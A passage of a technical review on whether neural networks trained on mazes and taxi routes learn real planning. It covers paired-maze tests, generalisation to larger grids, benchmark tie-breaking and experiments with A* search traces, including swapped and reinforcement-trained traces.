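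It is best to count a pair as passed only if the model gets both mazes right. On pairs whose answers differ, a model that always answers both mazes the same way gets half of the mazes right but passes no pairs, and a model that guesses at random at a two-way fork passes a quarter of the pairs. A model that solves 80% of the mazes could pass between 60% and 80% of the pairs, depending on how often it gets both mazes in a pair wrong.

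Greedy rollouts can hide a weak response to the edit, but the probabilities at the fork reveal it. One measure is the shift in log-odds between the two mazes:

shift = log[*P*(right | B) / *P*(down | B)] − log[*P*(right | A) / *P*(down | A)]

If the probability of going right rises from 0.1 in A to 0.3 in B, and the remaining probability goes to the downward branch, the greedy path doesn't change but the shift is 1.35. The edit has moved the model's prediction toward the correct branch, but not enough for the model to choose it. A shift near zero means the edit had almost no effect on the probabilities.

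Other edits test other habits:

| Change | What a planner would do | What a pattern completer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Move only the goal | Switch branches when the goal is down the other one | Keep its usual branch, or turn toward the goal regardless of walls |
| Open or close one connection | Switch only if the best route changes | Make the same choice before and after |
| Start on a wrong branch | Walk back out, or take another legal route | Continue as on a training path, through a wall if necessary |
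| Make the goal unreachable | Stop, or report that there is no path | Write a path that ends at the goal anyway |
| Change the generator | Stay accurate if its method suits the new mazes | Fail where the old regularities no longer hold |
| Lengthen the path | Stay accurate up to the limit of its computation | Fail more often as forks accumulate |
| Enlarge the grid | Stay accurate, perhaps with more computation | Fail where the training paths offer no guide |

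Moving the goal is the simplest edit because it doesn't change the connection list. In maze A, moving the goal one cell to the right changes a single token and makes the other branch correct. Both neighbours are then equally near the goal, so a rule of heading straight for it no longer favours either one.

Editing a connection takes more care. Closing a passage on the only route makes the goal unreachable, and opening one in an acyclic maze adds a loop and four tokens. Swapping one passage for another, as in B and C, avoids both problems. The swap should also be far from the fork and the goal, or a model could pass the test by looking only a cell or two ahead.

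Tests that start the model on a wrong branch are harder to interpret. A model trained only on paths that never turn back may not have learned that it can retrace its steps, even if it knows the correct route. In a maze with loops, researchers can choose a wrong turn that rejoins the route further on, so the model can recover without turning back.

Testing with an unreachable goal has a similar problem. If every training path ended at the goal, the model was never trained to write anything else. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a benchmark for language models that read images, avoids this by including an explicit question about whether a path exists. In text mazes, the length of the prompt can reveal the answer. A 6 by 6 acyclic maze with one passage closed has 34 connections instead of 35, so a model could learn to answer "no path" whenever the list is short. The test set therefore also needs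 mazes where one passage is closed but the goal is still reachable.

Switching between spanning-tree generators doesn't change the prompt's length, because they all produce the same number of connections on a given grid. If the new mazes have loops, a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model was completing patterns, because a model that used dead-end filling would fail on them too. Longer paths can be tested in the same maze by choosing endpoints that are further apart, but the longer and shorter paths should have the same number of forks to isolate the effect of length.

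### From 6 by 6 to 7 by 7

Enlarging the grid is the most common of these tests and the hardest to interpret, because it changes several things at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tried it on jirpy, whose training mazes were dense only within 6 by 6 areas. They also tested hallway, which had trained only on forkless mazes. These are the results for 256 mazes of each kind on a 7 by 7 lattice:

| Test | jirpy, depth-first | jirpy, with loops | jirpy, forkless | hallway, depth-first |
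|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 29.3% | 21.1% | 52.7% | 36.7% |
| Valid path | 29.7% | 26.6% | 59.8% | 41.4% |
| Goal reached | 98.4% | 98.4% | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| First move | 60.2% | 54.3% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Random path token, endpoints excluded | 88.7% | 79.7% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

The paper's column headings and caption disagree about which results belong to the depth-first mazes and which to the mazes with loops. The headings are almost certainly right. In an acyclic maze, a rollout that reaches the goal legally without matching the solution must have gone into a dead end and come back, which jirpy rarely does. Its exact and valid scores should therefore nearly coincide, as they do at 29.3% and 29.7%. The wider gap between 21.1% and 26.6% is what one would expect from mazes with more than one route. (There may be another slip in hallway's results on mazes with loops, which the table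 above leaves out. They are 74.2% valid and 28.9% reaching the goal, although in every other column more rollouts reach the goal than are valid.)

Jirpy's exact matches on depth-first mazes fell from 82.4% on the 6 by 6 lattice to 29.3%, but 98.4% of its rollouts still ended at the goal. At least 68.7% therefore reached it by an illegal path. Its exact-match score is close to the 26% that following corridors and guessing at forks would achieve on the earlier 6 by 6 example. Its accuracy on first moves is also not clearly better than guessing.

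Jirpy's accuracy on tokens inside the path also fell, from 99.2% to 88.7%. Most of those tokens are in corridors, where there is nothing to plan, so jirpy was evidently having trouble reading the connections. A model that gets each of ten such tokens right independently with probability 0.887 completes all ten only 30% of the time, so jirpy would have failed many of these mazes even if it had chosen the correct branch every time. Its failures therefore don't establish that it had learned only habits for small mazes and no general method.

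The larger lattice alone was probably not the cause, because jirpy's exact matches on forkless mazes rose from 38.7% to 52.7% when the lattice grew. Forkless mazes have relatively short connection lists, whereas a full 7 by 7 depth-first maze has 13 more connections than a full 6 by 6 one.

### Longer prompts and position encoding

A transformer needs some way to represent the order of its tokens, and this can limit the length of prompt it can handle. With learned position embeddings, the network adds a separate trained vector to the token in each position. If no training example reached position 200, the vector for that position has never been trained. Rotary encoding instead rotates the query and key vectors, which determine how much attention one position gives another, by angles proportional to their positions. For a query *q* at position *i* and a key *k* at position *j*, the attention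 score is

score = *q*ᵀ *R*(*j* − *i*) *k*

where *R* is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. A longer prompt still contains some unfamiliar distances, but most of the short ones occurred in training.

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers on full 5 by 5 mazes and sparse 6 by 6 mazes, all placed inside a 7 by 7 lattice so that every cell's token appeared in training. They then tested the models on mazes with more connections, and only models with rotary encoding generalized. The best model with learned embeddings was slightly more accurate than the best rotary model on prompts of familiar length, but it could not handle prompts with more connections than it had seen in training.

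A failure on a larger maze can come from the position encoding, even if the model would otherwise have found the route. Spies and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They added connections by changing activations inside the model that uses learned position embeddings, which left the prompt at a familiar length, and the model sometimes took the new connections into account.

Jirpy probably used learned position embeddings too, since Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe its architecture as identical to GPT's. But position encoding cannot have made it fail completely, because on 7 by 7 depth-first mazes it still started every path in the right cell and identified where every path should end.

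Lengthening the prompt without changing the maze can help separate the two explanations. Repeating 13 of the connections in a 6 by 6 maze gives a list of 48 entries, the same as for a 7 by 7 maze. If accuracy falls as far as it does on real 7 by 7 mazes, prompt length is probably the cause. Repeated entries are also unusual, which might itself lower accuracy, so a second test could repeat some connections and remove others from parts of the maze that don't affect the solution, keeping the total at 35.

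### Taxi routes with forced detours

The best-known test of starting a model on a wrong branch uses a street map instead of a maze. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then a list of directions such as "north" and "north-east". The prompt never includes the map, so the model has to learn it from the routes.

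The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and random walks. Given pairs of endpoints not in the training data, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argue that counting legal moves can make a model look better than it is. In their example, a player who picks columns at random in Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Their measures test whether the model treats routes to the same place alike and routes to different places differently.

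Here a "state" is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. Take two routes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that lead to states *q*₁ and *q*₂. The model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and let *B*ₘ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Then

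```
distinction recall      share of B that the model accepts after s1 but not after s2
distinction precision   share of Bm that is legal from q1 but not from q2
compression precision   1 if Bm is empty and 0 otherwise, for pairs with q1 = q2
```

All three are averages over many pairs. Compression is a strict test, because a pair fails if even one continuation has a probability just above 0.01 after one route and just below it after the other.

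| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-move scores are rounded, and no model was perfect. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of endpoints and added a false street only when no real street could explain the directions. The reconstructed map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

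In the detour test, the model wrote a route one move at a time, and with some probability at each move the researchers replaced its choice with a random legal one. A valid way to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of routes that were valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per move | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
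| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the replacement was the legal move that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell to 51%.

In the 1% column, the model trained on shortest routes seems to have failed nearly every time a detour pushed it off its route. Its training set has 120 million tokens in 2.9 million sequences, or about 38 moves per route. If the test routes were about as long, 68% of them would contain no detour, which is almost exactly the share that the model completed. Its training routes never contained a wrong turn, so it had no examples of recovering from one. The model trained on random walks, which were full of indirect routes, recovered easily from occasional detours.

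### Did the taxi model lack a map?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that the random-walk model's map is incoherent. They could read the taxi's current intersection and the legal moves there almost perfectly from the model's activations. They argue that the model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it.

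They attribute much of this to the test conditions. Training walks started a typical distance of 9 moves from the destination, but the endpoint pairs used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 moves apart. The model was often still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 or more moves. Such situations made up 5.4% of test positions but only 0.1% of training positions, and the model's internal signal for its current position became weak in them.

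Beckmann and colleagues found the same problem in the compression measure. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection and could identify the intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, although 94 pairs failed the compression test. When they kept the routes the same and only moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Low compression can therefore reflect unfamiliar distances as well as an incoherent map. When they reinforced the signal for the correct position throughout a ride, success on the harshest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

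These results don't show that the model plans. It relies on an internal estimate of the destination's direction to choose among legal moves. When the researchers removed this estimate, the model's moves remained legal, but it rarely reached distant destinations. Heading toward the destination works well on Manhattan's streets, where most turns lead roughly in the direction they point, but in a maze it would often lead into a dead end.

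The defence also applies only to the random-walk model. The models trained on shortest routes had far worse detour scores, and Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections in them. The explanation may not apply to jirpy either, because a taxi model outputs directions and has to keep track of its own position, while a maze model like jirpy outputs the name of each cell it enters.

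*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same taxi measures to evaluate a change in training objective. Its method raised compression precision on the shortest-route data without lowering distinction precision. Evaluations need to report both because a model that treated all routes alike would score well on compression without distinguishing any of them.

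### Networks that run for longer

Some recurrent networks can do more computation on larger mazes by applying the same layers more times, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. These networks produce a whole path at once and revise it with each pass. If such a network has learned a step-by-step method on small mazes, repeating the step more times should solve larger ones.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested whether a network could solve larger mazes than those it was trained on. The network reads the maze as an image and marks every position on the path. Each layer combines information only from nearby positions, so the network must repeat its layers many times before a distant dead end can affect what it marks. They trained it on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 and tested it on 10,000 of 13 by 13. It solved about half of the larger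 mazes with the 20 repetitions used in training, and over 70% with five more. They used the network's confidence to choose which repetition's output to take as the answer, so the choice didn't require knowing the solution.

This is also a paired comparison, with the same weights and mazes but more computation. We would expect the extra computation to help a network that uses something like dead-end filling, where each repetition removes a little more of the maze. It would probably do little for a network that had merely memorized what small mazes look like. The researchers scored these results by exact match, which is fair because the mazes were generated by depth-first search and each has only one solution.

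These early networks also suffered from "overthinking". If they ran for too long, they lost the answer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent this. They supplied the original maze again at every repetition, so that the network could not forget it, and they trained the network to improve partial solutions. During training, it runs for a random number of repetitions *n*, and then has to reach the solution in another *k*, without any record of how many came before. The training loss combines this with the ordinary loss after a full run:

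*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*_full + *α* *L*_progressive

where *α* sets the balance between the two. This discourages the network from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth repetition. After training on 9 by 9 mazes, the improved network solved mazes as large as 201 by 201 with a high success rate. Those have about 500 times the area, so this is strong evidence of a general method.

The method generalised only in some respects. Knutson and colleagues confirmed that this network and another of the same size worked well on larger mazes if the networks ran for long enough. But they also found that accuracy dropped when the start had several neighbours, a weakness that a test changing only maze size would have missed.

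*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) tests longer paths and larger mazes separately. Its network was trained on 39 by 39 mazes to output routes of up to 100 moves. For longer routes, the researchers ran it again from the point it had reached. It was nearly perfect on 39 by 39 mazes regardless of route length, but its accuracy declined on 99 by 99 mazes. The first result shows that the network can continue a long route in stages, although it never has to produce more than 100 moves at a time. The larger mazes test whether it can find the right direction when the goal is further away than in any training maze.

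*Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) compares a successor with the earlier architecture, but only on new mazes of the training size, 39 by 39. The successor solved 61.6% of them and the earlier architecture 37.4%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with standard deviations of 35.0 and 38.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The successor's best run solved 90.7%.

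### Maze-Hard and its many shortest paths

Most of the recent recurrent solvers use a benchmark called Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes. Every maze is 30 by 30, so the standard score measures performance on new mazes of the same size and doesn't test extrapolation to other sizes.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) lists some of the published scores. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has two recurrent parts that work at different speeds, scored 74.5%. The Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller and simpler network, scored 85.3%, and its 2026 successor PTRM scored 86.73%. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports 92.0% for its own network.

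These models all revise their answers repeatedly, but the repetition may matter less here than it did in the work of Schwarzschild and colleagues. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that when the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves a maze from Maze-Hard, it nearly always finds the solution very early in the run. The benchmark doesn't test whether the later steps would help on a larger maze.

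The standard score is also a poor fit for these mazes because it requires an exact match with one stored path. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ shortest paths. If it has 10,000, a perfect planner that chose among them at random would match the stored one only once in 10,000 attempts on average.

A model with a high score must therefore have learned how the benchmark breaks ties as well as how to find short paths. The tie-breaking rule is apparently simple. He and Wu solved the mazes by spreading a signal outward from the goal and following it back from the start. They broke ties between equally good directions with a fixed order that they had fitted to the training mazes. This reproduced the stored path in all 1,000 test mazes. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) gives its order as down, left, right, up, and notes that a valid shortest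 path can fail to match the stored one.

In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, 92.0% of the network's answers matched exactly, but 99.7% traced a connected route between the start and the goal. Ties between equally short routes account for at most the 7.7 points between these figures, because some of the other routes may have been too long.

Chen and colleagues addressed the problem by also accepting any shortest path. By this standard, their energy-based network solved 94.07% of the mazes with one attempt and 94.77% when it made five attempts and kept the one with the best energy score. The remaining failures are real errors, but they may be small. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, most of the wrong answers were slightly too long, and typically about 90 cells of each wrong path lay on some shortest path. Several separately trained models failed on the same few mazes.

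A newer benchmark, Maze-Unique, has the same grid size and number of mazes, but each maze has only one shortest path, 100 to 140 cells long, so exact match is a fair measure. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, networks with 9,000 to 128,000 parameters solved an average of 98.9% to 99.9% of these mazes, counting only the training runs that passed a check on separate mazes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model scored far lower on Maze-Hard, but the networks and the mazes both differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of ties between shortest paths.

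Maze-Unique may also require less planning. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) solves its mazes by dead-end filling, so loops must rarely interfere with that method, and a model can do well without comparing routes. Maze-Hard has many alternative routes, so a model has to compare path lengths across the whole maze.

He and Wu tested their method on larger mazes, up to 240 by 240, or 64 times the training area, and it solved all of them. But they had built the outward spread from the goal into the method and fitted only the starting end and the tie-breaking order, so its success at every size follows from the design. Bansal and colleagues' network had to learn its method from 9 by 9 examples, so its success on larger mazes is much better evidence that training can produce a general procedure.

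## Rollouts that write out a search before the path

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so unlike some recurrent networks, it cannot run more steps of computation for the first cell of a path when the maze is larger. But it runs all of its layers again for every token it writes. A model that writes out a search before the path therefore does more computation on mazes that need more searching, and each step can build on earlier ones. The text also looks like a record of how the model found the path, though researchers disagree about whether it is.

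### A* and its trace

The search in these experiments is usually A*, an algorithm that keeps two sets of cells. The frontier holds cells that it has found but not yet explored from, and the closed set holds cells that it has finished with. For each cell *n* it computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of moves from the start by the best route found so far, and *h* is an estimate of the number of moves left. In mazes the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. At each step, A* takes the frontier cell with the lowest total, closes it and adds its open neighbours to the frontier. It stops when it closes the goal. Walls can only lengthen a route, so the estimate is never too high, and the path that A* finds is always a shortest one.

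Lehnert and colleagues record each of these operations as five tokens: "create" for adding a cell to the frontier or "close" for closing it, then the cell's *x* and *y*, then *g* and *h*. Their example is a 3 by 3 maze with the start at (0,2) and the goal at (1,0):

```
create 0 2 c0 c3     add the start: 0 moves so far, about 3 left
close  0 2 c0 c3     explore from it
create 0 1 c1 c2     its only open neighbour
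close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1     a fork: both neighbours have a total of 3
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1     explore the first of them
create 1 0 c3 c0     the goal
close  1 0 c3 c0     finished
plan 0 2   plan 0 1   plan 0 0   plan 1 0
```

The trace takes 45 tokens, while the path takes only 12. The route through (1,1) is equally short, but A* broke the tie the other way and never explored it.

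Each line of the trace requires only a small step, such as finding a cell's open neighbours or the lowest total on the frontier. Writing the path afterwards is harder, because the model writes it from the start cell and the trace doesn't state which branch of a fork led to the goal. To work that out, the model has to find where the goal was created, identify the cell that closed just before that, and repeat this back to the fork. In the example, the fact that (1,1) never closed is enough to identify the branch, but in a larger maze A* often closes cells on both branches. Even with a perfect trace, the model therefore still faces some of the difficulty of the star graphs.

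### Models trained on traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters on mazes with randomly placed walls. Some models learned to write only the path, and others to write the search trace and then the path. On the data where A* broke ties in a fixed way, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the output of A* token for token.

The trace-trained models met this standard on more than 90% of the test mazes, although their outputs were thousands of tokens long. For an output of 2,000 tokens, a 90% success rate corresponds to about one wrong token in 19,000. The path-only models wrote about a tenth as much and did worse. Their accuracy fell sharply with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, and even the smallest trace-trained model beat a much larger path-only one. With enough training data, the path-only models matched the weakest of the trace-trained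 models.

The gap also grew with maze size. For the largest models, Nolte and colleagues quote a gap of under 4 points on 10 by 10 mazes and about 51 points on 30 by 30 mazes.

Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to the search, which lets the model compute what it needs as it goes. But although both kinds of model were trained on the same number of mazes, the trace-trained models had about ten times as many tokens to learn from in each maze and did about ten times as much computation when tested. Either difference might have helped even if the trace had been useless as a search.

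Searchformer refers to a further stage, in which a trace-trained model learns from its own shorter traces. Lehnert and colleagues did this only for Sokoban. They began with a 45-million-parameter model trained on traces from a version of A* that broke ties at random, so the model could write many different traces for one puzzle. They sampled 32 outputs for each training puzzle and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original. Then they trained the model on the new collection and repeated the process twice more.

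The share of Sokoban puzzles solved optimally rose from 90.8% to 93.7%, a small gain of about six of the 200 test puzzles. The final model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. These are the paper's best-known figures, but neither is for mazes.

Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model found a more efficient way to search than A*. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call that claim questionable because A* is provably optimal. This objection is not decisive, because A* is efficient for a given estimate of the remaining distance, and a network that had learned a better estimate could reasonably explore fewer states. The more serious problem is how the traces were selected. Any shorter trace qualified if the solution after it was optimal, so the procedure would reward leaving out steps as much as searching well.

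*Dualformer* (2024) extends this work by training on traces with some steps removed. The model can answer with or without a trace, so researchers can compare the two kinds of answer without training separate models. In the paper's 15 by 15 example, adding the word "plan" to the prompt produces only a path, and adding "create" produces a trace and then a path. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the shortened traces as evidence that a trace can help without recording a proper search. But the remaining steps are still true of the maze, so they could be useful as a partial search.

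### Replaying the trace

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the traces themselves in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes in 30 by 30 grids. One group trained on acyclic mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and another on mazes with random walls like Searchformer's.

Their checker replays each trace line by line, keeping its own frontier and closed set. It rejects the trace at the first illegal operation, such as creating a wall cell, creating a cell that is not next to the last closed one, or closing a cell that is not on the frontier. It also rejects traces that never close the goal and traces that lead to a different path from the one the model then writes. None of these errors concerns the order in which A* would choose cells, and Valmeekam and colleagues say they don't check traces for optimality. A valid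 trace is therefore a legal search of the maze, but not necessarily the one A* would have carried out.

They then made a second, "swapped" training set by shuffling the traces among the mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the trace of a search through a different maze, between different endpoints. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes of each kind for which the model wrote a valid path to the goal. In brackets is the share of those solved mazes for which the model's trace was also valid, which was always zero for the swapped models.

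| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson, path only | Trained on Wilson, correct traces | Trained on Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on random walls, correct traces | Trained on random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% | 40.8% (89.0%) | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% (97.2%) | 85.0% | 44.6% (93.0%) | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% | 19.9% (85.4%) | 29.0% |
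| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, correct traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 79.9%, and swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. The choice of test mazes could produce about that much difference between the two kinds of trace by chance, so it is safest to treat them as equal. On mazes with random walls, swapped traces did far better than correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). They still did better when Valmeekam and colleagues retrained both models from a different random start (86.8% against 64.9%) and when they shuffled the traces differently (86.4%).

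The swapped model's training traces were unrelated to the mazes, so it learned to write a plausible search through an imaginary maze. In 59.4% of its rollouts, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the frontier, usually because the search began somewhere other than the start. In another 30.5%, the first error was a step into a wall. The model still solved the real maze after writing these searches.

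The model's success is evidence that the network works out internally where the branches lead, because the irrelevant trace gives it no information about which ones to take. On a path with ten two-way forks, for example, a model would have to choose correctly at each fork about 98% of the time to solve 83% of mazes.

### Why correct traces can do worse

A model trained on correct traces has to finish a long search before it can write a path, so it may never write one if the search goes wrong. Across all five kinds of test maze, 31.1% of the traces from the random-walls model were malformed, compared with 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. That gap is larger than the gap in their average accuracy, which is about 17 points. The two Wilson models show the same pattern, at 35.8% and 10.1%.

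This may explain why the swapped models did better on unfamiliar mazes. In the open chambers of a drunkard's-walk maze, A* handles many more neighbours and ties than in a Wilson maze, so the model trained on correct traces has to write a kind of search that was not in its training data. The swapped model writes the same kind of trace whatever the maze, so it at least reaches an answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned a search that works at any length. They trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, and tested it on shorter and longer ones:

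| Length of the A* trace | Valid path | Valid trace among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (training range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

They conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. The hardest set is very demanding because a trace of more than 4,000 tokens covers nearly the whole maze. A maze on a 15 by 15 lattice has 449 open cells, counting passages as cells, and creating and closing each cell takes ten tokens.

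Accumulated errors would lower accuracy on long traces even for a model that had learned the right procedure, but the drop here is too steep for that alone. If errors occurred at a constant rate per token, and traces in the training range averaged about 2,250 tokens, a model that solved 67.8% of those mazes would solve about 52% at 3,750 tokens and 48% at 4,250. It would also solve about 92% at 500 tokens, well above the actual 72.8%. The model did worse than expected on both sides of its training range, which suggests that unfamiliar length itself lowers accuracy. The position encoding could be responsible for some of this, as it can be with longer mazes, so the result doesn't clearly show whether the model had learned the individual search steps.

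### Reinforcement learning on the answer

Large reasoning models usually get further training that rewards correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way using GRPO, a common method. For each maze, the model generates 16 rollouts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The table shows each model's results on the kind of maze it was trained on, before GRPO and at the last reported GRPO checkpoint.

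| Training mazes and traces | Valid path, before | Valid path, after | Valid trace among solved, before | Valid trace among solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper gives the first model's initial trace validity as 97.1% here and 97.7% elsewhere.)

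After the extra training, the swapped Wilson model solved nearly every maze, but its traces still searched mazes other than the one it was given. The random-walls model with correct traces changed the most. The share of mazes it solved with a valid trace fell from 45.6% to 38.7%, while the share it solved with an invalid trace rose from 10.6% to 50.4%. Across all test mazes, the share of its rollouts whose first error was closing a cell that was not on the frontier rose from 18.0% to 40.2%.

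This is more direct evidence than the swapped traces, because the model had learned from real searches and then came to rely less on writing them correctly. But the checker rejects a trace for any error, so one with 300 legal operations and a single mistake counts as invalid, even though most of the search may still have been useful. The drop therefore means that fully correct traces became less common, but it doesn't establish how much of the search remained.

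### Search, computation or format

The models with correct traces may write out a search and then read the path off the result, which would explain why 97.7% of solved Wilson mazes came with a valid trace. The mazes with random walls offer some further support. They often have several shortest paths, and in 81.1% of the solved ones, the model wrote the same path that its trace had found. A model that didn't use the trace would often have written a different path, unless the same way of breaking ties had shaped both.

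Even among the Wilson model's legal searches, about one in six was followed by a path that didn't match the search, across the five kinds of maze. Some mismatches are unsurprising if the model has to work back from the goal through the trace to read off the path.

The success of swapped traces doesn't refute this explanation, because it concerns a different network. A model can learn to solve mazes without a relevant trace, but one trained on relevant traces may still use them. A better test would be to edit only the trace. In Searchformer's 3 by 3 example, one could replace the closing of (0,0) with the closing of (1,1), so that the search reaches the goal by the other route, which is also legal and equally short. If the model then writes the path through (1,1), it is using the trace, whereas if it still writes the path through (0,0), it found that path some other way.

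The swapped models need a different explanation. Perhaps the extra tokens supply computation. Each one gives the network another pass through its layers, and later tokens can use the results regardless of what the words are. Training on a meaningless filler token repeated a few thousand times would test this, because the filler would provide the computation without any search.

Computation cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, using 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, and it recovered when they swapped all of them. Traces of similar length give a model similar amounts of computation, so something else must have caused the dip. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

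Consistency is a plausible condition for success, but it doesn't explain why a trace helps at all. A single sentence repeated before every answer would be perfectly consistent. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt, chosen because

P(valid path | maze + added text) > P(valid path | maze)

This describes the benefit but doesn't explain what causes it. Their paper comes from the same research group as the swapped-trace experiment, so it expands on the group's interpretation and is not an independent check.

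Swapped traces may also teach the model about mazes in general, since each one is still a coherent search. To predict one, a model has to learn which coordinates are adjacent, how far apart cells are, and how passages continue. Path-only training provides far fewer tokens for learning this, and the path-only model's 10.0% on Wilson mazes suggests that it had learned very little. If this explanation is right, a model trained on swapped traces might keep much of its advantage when made to answer without writing a trace. Dualformer's control words are a convenient way to test this.

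Results with a larger pretrained model are consistent with this view. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written as sentences:

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
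| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They describe these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, mainly because the model with swapped traces did far better than the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the comparison with path-only training shows that the content of the trace did matter for this model. Swapped traces gave almost no benefit anywhere and hurt performance considerably on the drunkard's-walk mazes. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and every depth-first maze the model solved came with a valid trace.

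Qwen3-8B may already have been trained on mazes, as Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge, and it is about twenty times as large as the model trained from scratch. Either difference could explain why it managed on Wilson mazes without traces. The finding that irrelevant traces work as well as correct ones therefore holds for one size of model trained from scratch, and may depend on how badly that model does with paths alone.

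Valmeekam and colleagues argue that people should not assume that written steps explain an answer, and that it is safer to check the answer itself. They don't claim that the steps can never be meaningful. Checking the answer is easy in a maze, but often isn't in the tasks where large models write out their reasoning.

### Longer traces and harder mazes

People often take a long trace as a sign that a model is working harder on a difficult problem. In a maze, the length of the trace that A* would write independently measures how much searching the maze requires. Valmeekam and colleagues compared this length with the lengths of their models' traces using the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the rankings agree.

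Over all the test mazes, the Wilson model had a Pearson correlation of 0.008 and a Spearman correlation of 0.41. On Wilson mazes alone, the Pearson correlation was 0.40 and the Spearman correlation 0.98, so ranking the mazes by trace length gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by difficulty. The Pearson correlation is probably much lower because a few rollouts ran towards the limit of 32,000 tokens. On mazes with random walls, both correlations were 0.02.

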